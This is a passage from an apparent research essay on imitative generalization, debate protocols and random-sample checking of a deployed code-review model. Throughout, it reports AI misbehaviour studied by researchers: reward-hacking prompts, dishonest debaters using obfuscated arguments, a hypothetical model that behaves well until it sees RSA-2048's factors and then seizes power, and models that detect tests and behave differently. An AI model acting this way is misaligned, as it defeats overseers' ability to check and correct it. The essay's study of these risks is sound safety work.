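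The researchers tested the method on five collections of texts with known topics. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well each statement picked out the right texts. The average was 0.64, compared with 0.27 when a language model simply proposed topics from examples. It was 0.56 without the vectors and 0.53 without the repeated replacement.

This method is similar to Christiano's search over codes, because in both the computer adjusts numbers and a model turns them into words. The result suggests that the lack of a gradient for text is manageable, at least for short descriptions. But the method chose statements by how well they fitted the data, and a language model decided which texts they applied to. Nobody rated how plausible the statements were or used them to label a different dataset.

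### Proposing rules and applying them

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested whether language models can find a rule from a few examples. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules per round, for up to three rounds. A program applied each rule to the examples and selected the one that got the most right. GPT-4 then revised that rule using the examples the rule got wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which every new example was answered correctly.

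| Task | GPT-4 answering directly | Best rule after three rounds of five |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which objects switch on a machine | 28.0% | 59.0% |
| Translating commands in an invented language | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Transforming lists of numbers | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Transforming small coloured grids | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The researchers also tested the rules on longer lists and larger grids than those in the examples. Accuracy generally fell less with the written rules than with direct answers, except when measured by the percentage of grid tasks that were completely correct. This supports the hope that a lesson written in words will carry over to D\*, but these inputs differed from the examples mainly in size.

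GPT-4 was much worse at applying the rules than at proposing them. When it replaced the program as the interpreter in the invented-language task, the share of tasks it got completely right fell from over 80% to almost zero. A language model that writes good candidates for Z may therefore still perform badly as f.

Qiu and colleagues also found some evidence that selecting rules by fit alone can make results worse. In the invented-language task, proposing one rule per round solved 95% of the tasks, compared with 85% for five per round. They suspect that choosing among more rules led to ones that fitted the given examples but generalised worse.

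GPT-4 also tended to add exceptions to its rules. For example, it changed "remove the value 2" to a rule that removed 6 if the list contained it and otherwise removed 2. A person would probably find this rule implausible, and a score based on a human prior could penalize it. Ellis's system for guessing number concepts had such a score, but this search did not.

### Prompts that compete with trained weights

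The best evidence on competitiveness comes from prompt optimization. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a record of attempts at a task, together with feedback, and rewrite the instructions. If the new instructions did better on a small batch of examples, they joined a pool of candidates for further rewriting.

The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B. A rollout is one scored attempt at a task.

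| | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the original model on six tasks | 9.62 points | 3.68 points |
| Average number of rollouts | 3,936 | 24,000 |
| Score on AIME-2025, a set of mathematics problems | 32.00% | 38.00% |

Text can therefore hold enough information to compete with changes to the weights on some tasks. But the model combined the text with what it already knew, and GRPO still did better on AIME-2025. These results are weak evidence about a case like protein folding, where much of the knowledge might have to come from D and might be hard to put into words.

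The instructions written for Qwen3 8B also helped another model. They raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for instructions that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the benefit was evidently not specific to one model, which is a good sign for a Z that people have to use. The result doesn't show whether an engineer could follow the instructions equally well.

GEPA chooses which instructions to rewrite from those that do best on at least one example, even if their average is lower. On four of the tasks, this gained 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always rewriting the instructions with the highest average. A search for Z would probably benefit from the same variety, since the text that treats snow as an accident of how the data was collected may come from revising a candidate that initially scores badly.

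Judging text by its meaning can miss its effect on a model. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for instructions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. The instructions it found added harmless trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and someone rating them for plausibility would have seen nothing dangerous. With these instructions, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, largely because the model copied a placeholder from them where its answer should have been.

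People would be unlikely to make that mistake, so it is mainly a risk when a model answers in their place. Comparing f's answers with people's should reveal the mistake.

### Removing bad instructions after the search

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. After the search finished, a language model removed the instructions for cheating. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and models earned reward by following the hint.

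The removal is a crude substitute for the prior score, since it throws out strategies that people would reject. But if each candidate's score included people's judgments, the search could look for a better alternative to the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could carefully read the final instructions, because each run produces only one set.

One phrase that survived the cleaning, "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", made a model more likely to copy an answer from a fake grading program. A human assigning a prior score might well miss the phrase too.

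The researchers also gave GEPA examples of behaviour from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This improved the instructions, even when the examples left out the model's reasoning. It is a simple way to put some of a network's knowledge into words, and it could give a search for Z a better starting point. It only partly closed the performance gap, so the instructions probably left out some of what the network had learned.

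In another experiment, from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could get information through a designated query channel. Some of GEPA's instructions contained rules for predicting the needed information from visible features of the task, so the agents could succeed without the channel. Anyone reading the instructions could see this unexpected shortcut, much as a labeller could see a rule about snow.

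### What a complete run would need

The table compares these experiments with the full scheme.

| Work | What the search selected for | Who or what applied the text | Human prior score | Human labels on D\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Fit with the data | A language model | No | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | Correct answers on the examples | A program, or GPT-4 in some tests | No | No |
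| Agrawal and colleagues | Task score | A language model | No | No |
| Biddulph and Carroll | A flawed reward | A language model | No, but a model removed bad passages afterwards | No |

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024), which also treats text as the parameters of a model, lets developers write their prior knowledge into that text. This is useful, but a later rewrite could delete that knowledge if doing so improved the fit, whereas a prior score applies to every candidate.

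There is no known complete run of imitative generalization, although one may exist. The missing parts look feasible on a small scale. Researchers could use photos of an unfamiliar kind of animal, with a background that predicts the label in D but not in D\*. They would need known labels for D\*, kept hidden until the end.

Suppose people compare 200 pairs of candidate texts at five minutes per pair, which takes about 17 hours. They also make 6,000 judgments about single photos at 20 seconds each, some to train f and the rest to label a sample of D\*. That takes about 33 more hours, for a total of about 50.

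Part of this time has to go to texts that appear late in the search, because the models need retraining as Z changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking in trained weights, in edited prompts and in selection, where a system picks the best of several outputs. Researchers can describe part of selection's effect mathematically, but the paper doesn't assume that the guarantees for selection also hold for prompt editing. A search that edits Z therefore can't rely on those guarantees in place of fresh human judgments.

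The researchers would then train one network on people's labels for D\* and another directly on D, and test both on the rest of D\*. They should also compare the network trained on D with people using Z on held-out photos from D. If the people do much worse even after allowing for the background, Z isn't competitive, and the same form is unlikely to capture what needs to be learned in a harder problem.

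## What imitative generalization requires of the overseer

People, helped by copies of the current model, have to make all the judgments that the data can't settle. A small trial with animal photos would take them about 50 hours. The software company's payments problem would take far longer, and some of the judgments would be much harder.

### Two kinds of judgment, made again and again

During the search for Z, the overseer has to judge two things:

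- How plausible is a candidate Z? The engineer reads it without seeing the records.
- What does the candidate imply about one input? The engineer takes it as true, reads one past change and estimates how likely that change was to cause a fault.

The engineer has to answer both questions again as the search changes Z. People then use the final Z to label a sample of D\*.

The overseer can find it difficult to take Z as true. Suppose a candidate Z wrongly states that changes to the retry code are safe. An engineer who remembers customers being charged twice may still call such a change risky. The false candidate then fits the records better than it should, because the engineer answered from memory instead of from the candidate.

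### Why people compare pairs

Barnes considers it unreasonable to ask people for these probabilities directly. An engineer can't easily tell whether a page of claims about payments has a prior probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Judging which of two pages is more likely is easier, and the search needs only relative scores.

A common way to turn choices into scores assumes that

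chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If engineers choose A over B in 73% of comparisons, A's score is 1 point higher than B's. But the formula measures how consistently people choose A, which can differ from how much more plausible they find it. Suppose every engineer thinks A is twice as plausible as B. The scores should then differ by log 2, or about 0.7. If 99% of the engineers choose A, the formula gives a difference of 4.6, as if A were about 100 times as plausible. The company can reduce this error by also asking engineers how many times as plausible A is as B.

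Barnes also suggests asking whether a single edit makes Z more or less plausible. This saves reading, but the errors accumulate. If each judgment is off by about 0.5 points at random, the total after 500 edits is off by about 11 points (0.5 × √500). Engineers should sometimes compare the current version directly with a much earlier one.

### The cost of 500 versions

Suppose the search goes through 500 versions of Z, and each needs 50 comparisons and 200 answers about single records. That makes

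500 × (50 + 200) = 125,000 judgments.

At five minutes per comparison and two minutes per answer, this takes about 5,400 hours, or 2.7 years of full-time work. Reading all 60,000 records would take only 2,000 hours, or one year, so the company might do better to pay one engineer to read them all.

The scheme makes more sense when D is larger. With 60 million records, reading them all would take 2 million hours, while the number of judgments depends mainly on how many versions the search tries. People can also share the judgments. Thirty engineers could each spend about 180 hours on them, but if they divided the records instead, each would see only a thirtieth of the evidence.

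Even this total depends on the learned predictors. For each version, people judge only one record in 300, and f predicts the rest. Without f, people would need a million hours for the answers alone.

However, the choice of Z then depends on the predictors' errors. If 500 candidates are equally good and the errors in their predicted scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the candidate with the highest predicted score will be overrated by about 9 points on average. That is more than the 7-point difference between the two rules' prior scores in the husky example.

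Small errors in f also add up. If f overrates one candidate by 0.001 per record, that candidate's total over 60,000 records is 60 points too high. Checking 200 answers can't reveal such a small error. If f's errors on single records have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over 200 records is uncertain by about 0.007, which amounts to more than 400 points over all of D.

When only a few candidates remain, the engineers can concentrate on records where those candidates lead to different predictions. The warning about the retry code affected 50 records. One engineer could judge all 50 with and without the warning in a little over three hours, as long as f has correctly identified which records the warning affects.

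### Scoring a Z that nobody can read

These costs are for a candidate that an engineer can read in full. If Z is the size of a library, predicting with it will probably be easier than scoring it, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, because a prediction needs only a few relevant passages, while a score has to cover the whole text.

Irving, Shah and Hubinger (2022), in *Learning the smooth prior*, discuss why this is so difficult, and Hubinger calls it a serious obstacle to any version of the scheme. They treat Z as a model that produces statements on request. The prior probability of Z is then most naturally the probability that all of these statements are true. A single contradiction makes it zero, and many small doubts make it tiny. For 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% likely, it is

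0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

A low probability isn't a problem in itself, but the probability that all 1,000 statements are true depends heavily on how they are related. It is about 0.99 if they are all rewordings of one claim, and 0 if they conflict so that at least one must be false.

If Z states each of 100 independent lessons in ten ways, treating all 1,000 statements as independent gives a log probability of about −10, while counting each lesson once gives about −1. The first method would penalise Z by about 9 points for repetition alone.

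### Statements that shade into one another

Irving's example shows why the statements can't be sorted into independent groups of closely related statements. If a model produces Z from codes, as in Christiano's proposed search, similar codes should give similar sentences. Suppose one code gives a description of a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and another gives the statement that tomatoes are usually red. As the code moves gradually from the first to the second, the early sentences change only a word or two, such as "big" for "large", and the later ones have less and less to do with dogs.

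Suppose each statement is 90% likely to be true. The probability that several versions of the husky description are all true is also about 90%, and adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 81%. But the sentences in between have no clear dividing point, because each is closely related to its neighbors. The overseer also can't assume that each statement depends on only a few others, since smaller steps between sentences produce many more near-copies.

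*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes experiments by Bowman and colleagues in which a language model produced sequences like this, and almost all the intermediate sentences were grammatical. In one sequence, "i can't do it" came immediately before "i can do it". A Z that contained both would have zero probability, so the model might have to attach a probability to each statement instead of treating it as certain.

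### Judging a few statements at a time

People usually assess a large body of claims a few at a time. Irving speculates about an "n-way assumption", under which the probabilities of all sets of n statements are enough to calculate the probability of all of Z.

Taken literally, this assumption is false. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with a fair four-sided die and two sets of events.

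| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Events | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| Probability of each event | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of any two together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three together | 1/4 | 0 |

Rolling a 1 makes all three events in the first set happen, but no roll makes all three events in the second set happen. Someone who looks only at single events and pairs can't tell the two sets apart.

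Z could have the same kind of conflict. Suppose it contains three claims: the ledger updates before the receipt goes out, the receipt goes out before the bank confirms the payment, and the bank confirms the payment before the ledger updates. Any two can be true together, but all three can't.

Judging more statements at once doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we toss nine fair coins and consider ten statements. For each coin, one statement is that it came up heads, and the tenth is that the number of heads is even. Any given nine of the statements are all true with probability 1/512. All ten can never be true, because that would require nine heads, which is an odd number. If the tenth statement is instead that the number of heads is odd, every set of nine has the same probability, but all ten are true with probability 1/512.

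A dishonest AI debater could cite pairwise probabilities to make an inconsistent Z look plausible. It could also make a good Z look bad by presenting related statements as independent, so that ten versions of one 90% claim appear to have a joint probability of only 35%.

Rohin Shah worried that sufficiently capable debaters would eventually find arguments that exploit any false assumption of this kind. Irving replied that an assumption can be slightly false and still safe if the possible error is small enough. For example, some numerical algorithms have proven limits on their rounding errors, so no adversary, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds them. To use this defence for Z, researchers would need to know how n-way estimates fail and how much safety margin to add.

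Irving returned to the problem in a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, where he saw two ways to keep a system safe. The n-way estimates could come close enough to what the model represents that the safety margins cover the difference, or developers could get the model to act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

### Debating the score

Shah suggested that two AI debaters could argue about the score. For example, one claims that Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is 10⁻¹³ for the first half times 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other puts the second half at 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total 10⁻²⁴. They keep halving the part they disagree about, and with 1,000 statements they reach a single one after about ten halvings. A person then only has to judge how likely that statement is, given everything else in Z.

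Irving objected that "everything else in Z" is still far too much to consider. If the person looks at only one or two statements at that point, the method implicitly relies on the n-way assumption with n = 2. Shah thought the debaters could settle this last step too, by quoting from the rest of Z as they would from any large source. Irving didn't know what such a debate would look like, or whether a person could judge it.

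Probabilities also have to be consistent across debates. Suppose a fault has 40 possible causes, only one of which can be right, and in each of 40 debates a dishonest debater gives a different cause a 10% chance. Each figure might seem reasonable, but they add up to 400%. Irving expects that a working version of imitative generalization would have to sample many such figures and lower them when the total is too high. Debates that each cover only part of the question wouldn't do this.

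Hubinger suggests letting debaters point out how their opponent would have answered a different question. This could expose the 40 inconsistent figures, because a person can easily add them up. But it wouldn't help with an inconsistency spread over so many answers that no short summary could show it.

### The right prior as well as the right answers

When Z is too large to read, amplification or debate has to produce the plausibility judgments as well as the answers about single inputs. Christiano thought this added only a modest requirement, because answering hard questions already requires a sensible prior, but he also called it a particularly challenging case.

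Mistakes in the prior can do more damage than a wrong answer about one payments change, which may affect only that change. A wrong prior score can lead the search to a Z that affects every label in D\*. These mistakes are also harder to detect. The company can compare fault predictions with the recorded outcomes, but it has no record of how plausible a text should have seemed beforehand.

The scheme was meant to replace a network's inductive bias, its preference for short rules, with human judgment. If the copies that help the engineer share that preference, it would still influence the choice of Z.

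### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

To defend a false answer, the debater picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then defends both the claim and the step from it to the answer, dividing each in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, exactly one part is false at every stage, and each part is equally likely to be the false one. After ten stages there are 1,024 parts, and a judge who checks 20 of them has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

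The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks will be right.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but thought it might fail. An expert may distrust an approach because similar ones have become messy, and it is hard to prove to a judge that this intuition is right.

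Amplification has the same weakness. The engineer might divide a question about Z into subquestions that the copies can't answer reliably. People can't always tell such a division from one that leads to the right answer without going through the whole tree of subquestions.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to check for any mistake or robust enough to hold up despite several. They hoped that approaches such as imitative generalization could help with knowledge that models learn from patterns in data. But if this knowledge requires a Z too large to read, the overseer may need debate to score it, in which case obfuscated arguments become a problem again.

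### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which a prover defends an answer, an estimator assigns probabilities, and the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover claims that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
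3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the error. If they imply an error in the other direction, the prover loses points.
4. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round, and they repeat steps 2 and 3. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

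Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither side can tell which it is. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will usually pick a true one, and the estimator's probability for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

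Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the reward for wrong answers in this way. The estimator's computing needs are comparable to the prover's if each round has only a few subclaims. An honest prover can earn more, but only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subanswer changes with probability at most ε. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. Such rejections make debate less useful, but they don't help a dishonest prover.

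For example, if two thirds of all studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. A claim that 1,000 statements are all true is far less stable. It fails if even one is false, and the probability of this can be 1,000 times the probability that any particular statement is false, so ρ is 1,000. This protocol is therefore poorly suited to a debate about whether everything in Z is true.

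Splitting the claim in two each round gives a ρ of 2, but reaching a single statement takes about ten rounds. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is then 1 ÷ ρ^(rounds + 1), or 1/2,048. The limit on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of the error it must detect, so detecting an error that small could take about 4 million times as much computation as detecting an error of 1. Using more subclaims per round reduces the number of rounds, but the limit also contains the factor 2^(3 × subclaims), which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

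The first version of the proof contained a mistake because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected it. The version dated July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Reactions to the protocol were mixed. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes called the technical work very impressive. Another commenter argued that the result shouldn't much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions. Someone asked in reply whether the concern was that the estimator in the proof might need too many resources to be practical.

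A later experiment trained language models with the protocol on long multiple-choice problems with known answers. The training failed, and the researchers concluded that the models' small size wasn't the only reason. They found a mismatch between the theory's assumptions and how this kind of training works in practice. The protocol may be a way to score some large texts, but there is so far no evidence that developers can rely on it for Z.

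### A model trained on D inside the overseer

Amplification can also bring back the distribution shift that imitative generalization is meant to avoid. If the copies that help the engineer had learned only from past payments changes, the engineer's labels on D\* would depend on how well those copies generalise.

A commenter raised this objection, and Christiano replied that developers should train the copies, like f, on both D and D\* or separately for each. This is possible because the copies learn to imitate the overseer's judgments, which people can give for a new change without waiting to see whether it causes a fault.

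As in any amplification, the training also has to cover the subquestions, such as those about a payment service that is new in D\*. A separate model for D\* only has to handle the final Z, but a joint model that f uses throughout the search also needs answers about D\* for each version of Z, which could mean another 100,000 judgments for the company.

Another problem is that a very large Z can contain passages unrelated to any record in D. A passage about a currency the company has never handled, for example, can't affect how well Z fits the data, but it could decide the labels for many new changes.

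Christiano answers that the prior score covers every passage, including those that no record in D requires. Training would therefore reward the model that scores Z when it consults such a passage, for example to show that the passage makes Z unnecessarily complicated. This protection works only if the overseer can score all of Z.

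## Checking the deployed model by random sampling

Once the code reviewer is in use, the software company can measure how often it fails, whichever method the company used to train it. The check has four steps.

1. The model reviews every change, and the company records its verdicts.
2. After each verdict, a program selects the change for checking with a probability of 1%.
3. The engineer reviews the selected changes with the usual help, without seeing the model's verdicts.
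4. The company compares the two sets of verdicts and counts the failures.

Because the selection comes after the model's verdict, the model has no information about which changes the engineer will check when it answers. The company has to keep the engineer's verdicts out of the training data until the counting is finished, since a model can memorise labels it has trained on.

### What 3,000 checks without a failure prove

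With 10,000 changes a day, the company makes 100 checks a day, or 3,000 in thirty days. Suppose the model fails on a share p of all changes. Each check then has a probability of 1 − p of finding no failure, and the probability that n independent checks all find none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model fails on at least 0.1% of changes, the chance of finding no failures in a month's random sample of 3,000 is at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A month with no failures in the sample therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For a sample of n changes with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

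The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this particular model fails less than 0.1% of the time. That probability also depends on what the company knew about the model beforehand.

A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures every 100 days, because the model gives a million answers in that time. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need 3 million clean checks. About 900,000 of those checks would be on long changes. At four hours each, they would take 3.6 million hours, or 1,800 years of full-time work.

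The limit is also much weaker for any one kind of change. Suppose changes to encryption code make up 0.5% of the traffic.

| Kind of change | Checks, all without a failure | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Longer than 200 lines | 900 | 0.33% |
| Encryption code | 15 | 18% |

The company can improve the last figure by checking encryption changes more often. Checking half of them would give it 750 checks a month and a limit of 0.4%. It would then have to weight the results to get an overall rate.

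The company needs to decide in advance what counts as a failure. If the model disagreed with the engineer on 2% of all changes, as it did in the test on short ones, 3,000 checks would turn up about 60 disagreements. A month without failures is realistic only if failure means something rarer, such as approving a change that exposes customer data. Because the engineer's verdict is the standard, a check on the payments change would still compare the model's verdict with the engineer's guess.

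### Hubinger and Shah on what makes the check work

Christiano presented imitative generalization as a way to keep networks in the i.i.d. setting, where they work best. In a 2020 response, Evan Hubinger agreed that the scheme was valuable but disagreed about why. He argued that training data and deployment data always differ in at least one way, because developers train on the training data and act on the model's answers to the deployment data. A deceptive model might give more weight to the deployment data. Even with i.i.d. data, good performance on new inputs depends partly on the network's inductive bias, by the no-free-lunch argument.

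Hubinger saw the advantage as verifiability, meaning that developers can check any answer on D\* by asking a person who has access to Z. If they choose the checks at random, they get a representative sample of how the model behaves on average, even on inputs unlike its training data.

Rohin Shah doubted that verifiability differed from having i.i.d. data. If a model could predict the random number generator, for example, it could behave well only when someone was going to check. Shah also asked how verifiability would help with a model that follows human forecasts of an epidemic until someone factors RSA-2048, then predicts a billion cases and seizes power while everyone hides at home.

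Hubinger answered that a deceptive model has much more freedom if it knows that people will trust its answers than if it knows they will check some at random. When Shah asked how this differed from testing on a validation set, Hubinger pointed out that random checks work even if the training data are visibly different from the deployment data, because only the checked and unchecked inputs have to be alike.

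Shah accepted the guarantee but saw no need for a new term. Checking at random splits the deployment inputs into two i.i.d. samples, and the usual theorem lets developers apply the result from the checked sample to the unchecked one.

The model does better when the checked inputs resemble its training inputs, but developers can trust the measured failure rate if the checked inputs resemble the unchecked ones. For example, a company could train its reviewer only on short changes and still get a valid failure rate for long ones from a month of checks, though the rate might be high.

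They still disagreed about a shortcut Hubinger suggested, in which the overseer would look at the model's answer and its justification and judge whether the full procedure would have produced the same answer. This could take far less work than answering from scratch. Shah replied that the shortcut assumes people are convinced only by true claims. Hubinger shared some of this concern, but noted that debate already relies on a similar assumption, and proposed running full debates on a random sample of deployment inputs.

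For the code reviewer, the shortcut would be like the colleague's ten-minute check, which a model that aims to look right can pass. The company could use the shortcut for most checks, but it should compare some results with full reviews by an engineer who hasn't seen the model's answer.

### Whether imitative amplification lacks this check

Hubinger thought that plain imitative amplification, in which a model learns to copy the amplified overseer, offers no comparable check on inputs unlike the training data. Nobody can compute the ideal standard, HCH, which is an endless tree of people consulting people, so developers have to compare the model with a person who consults that same model.

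This claim seems too strong for answerable queries. The engineer can review the 450-line search page with help from copies of the model, and the company can compare that review with the model's own verdict. A random sample of such comparisons gives a valid estimate of how often distillation fails to reproduce the overseer's answer on D\*.

Hubinger's objection does apply to mistakes that the model and its copies share. If every copy overlooks a missing permission check and the engineer relies on the copies, the engineer and the model will both approve the change, and the company will record that they agreed.

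Small disagreements can also add up. Suppose the model differs from an engineer who consults copies in at most 0.1% of cases, for whole reviews and subquestions alike, and each question leads to ten subquestions. Now replace the ten copies with ten engineers, each of whom consults copies in turn. At least one of the ten subanswers changes in at most 10 × 0.1% = 1% of reviews. Replacing the copies one level further down can change up to another 10%. The model's verdict could therefore differ from this larger team's in up to

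0.1% + 1% + 10% = 11.1%

of cases, although it differs from the single engineer's in only 0.1%. This is a worst case, because many wrong subanswers won't change the verdict.

With imitative generalization, a person who can read all of Z needs no copies, so the check doesn't depend on the model. If Z is the size of a library, the person consults it through amplification or debate, so the check depends on the model again. Hubinger's distinction therefore holds best for a short Z. Under either scheme, the company can reduce this dependence by checking random subanswers as well as final verdicts, and by having engineers do some reviews without help.

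### A model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, and nobody is known to have found them. Anyone who has the primes can confirm them with a single multiplication. Christiano used this asymmetry to construct a model that behaves well until it sees the primes, and badly from then on. Testers can't catch this model by trying inputs, because they can't produce the primes that it easily recognises.

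| Check | Would the model pass? |
|---|---|
| Test on held-out labelled queries | Yes, because none of them contains the factors |
| Search for inputs that make it fail | Yes, even if the searchers understand the model perfectly, unless they can factor the number |
| Random checks before anyone finds the factors | Yes |
| Random checks after the model has seen the factors | No, if the company is still able to carry them out |
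| Inspection of the model's internals | No if the trigger is easy to recognise there, but possibly yes if the model disguises it |

The factors stand for any event that testers can't stage. Testers can put a false date in a prompt, but they can't fake a solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so a model could use such a solution as reliable evidence that its training is over.

Random checks eventually cover the period after the event, because the company draws them from the same days as the unchecked answers. If every verdict after the event is wrong, a 1% sample will include a wrong one after about 100 answers on average. But if the engineer takes a day to review it, the model will have given about 10,000 wrong verdicts by then. The company could reverse most of these, but the delay could cause irreversible harm if one wrong approval lets someone disable the checks.

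Christiano proposed making the search easier by letting the searcher describe an input without producing it, such as "any message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer helped by copies of the model would then judge how the model would respond. People who discussed the example pointed out that the searcher might describe an input that can't exist, and that the model's trigger might be hidden in a computation too complicated for anyone to recognise.

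Another suggestion was to let the searcher make small edits to the model's internals, because deleting one condition would turn "misbehave if the number has been factored" into "misbehave". This could wrongly flag useful abilities. For example, a safe model may need to predict what a hostile opponent would do, and a small edit could make the model behave that way itself.

### One failure in 100,000 answers

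A model can also pass random checks if its failures are rare and random, with no trigger. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this objection in a comment on *Learning the prior*, with the example of a model that gives a disastrous answer at random once in 100,000 inputs. The chance of no failure in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is 1/100,000. That chance is 90% for 10,000 training answers and 37% for the next 100,000 answers, so the chance of at least one failure in those 100,000 is 63%.

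The chance that the model passes training and then fails in use is about 57%. With a failure rate of about 1 in 42,000, it would be 72%. Better sampling wouldn't help, because the training inputs and later inputs in this example are already drawn independently from the same distribution. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at Kokotajlo's rate, the company would need about 300,000 checks, three times the number of later answers. It could review all 100,000 answers before acting on them, but that would remove most of the reason for using the model.

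Christiano agreed that random sampling limits only the average failure rate and that very rare failures need another solution. He considered this a separate robustness problem and hoped some generalised form of adversarial training would solve it. In his view, imitative generalization addresses an earlier difficulty. Without it, the overseer may not know enough to tell a good answer on D\* from a bad one, and searching for bad behaviour would then not help because nobody would recognise it.

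This division has influenced later work. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with splitting alignment into scalable oversight and the avoidance of rare catastrophes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers generate examples on which a model fails and train on them. In the system Ziegler discusses on the podcast, a text generator keeps producing outputs until a classifier accepts one.

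The company could similarly have a second model screen every approval, and train that model on dangerous changes that engineers write for the purpose. This might catch a reviewer that approves one such change in 100,000. It would be less effective against a disguised trigger that affected both models.

Christiano's answer reasonably describes the scheme's purpose. But a company deciding whether to let the model approve changes to its encryption code has to solve both problems, and a month of random checks that found no errors is evidence about only one of them.

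### How well models tell tests from real use

Random checks also assume that the model can't distinguish checked inputs from unchecked ones. Recent models are good at distinguishing tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports 2025 results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where a model acts as an agent. Models also mistook real use for tests too often.

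The ability has spread since then. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all six open-weight models it examined represent the difference internally. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

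A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour, and when it does, it doesn't always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

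The models' results depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they knew it was a test. The test measured whether they respected warnings. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed this, and in 22.8% of those where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference by itself, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially.

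Other models do behave better when they think they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative.

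cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether to adjust their estimate of its safety up or down.

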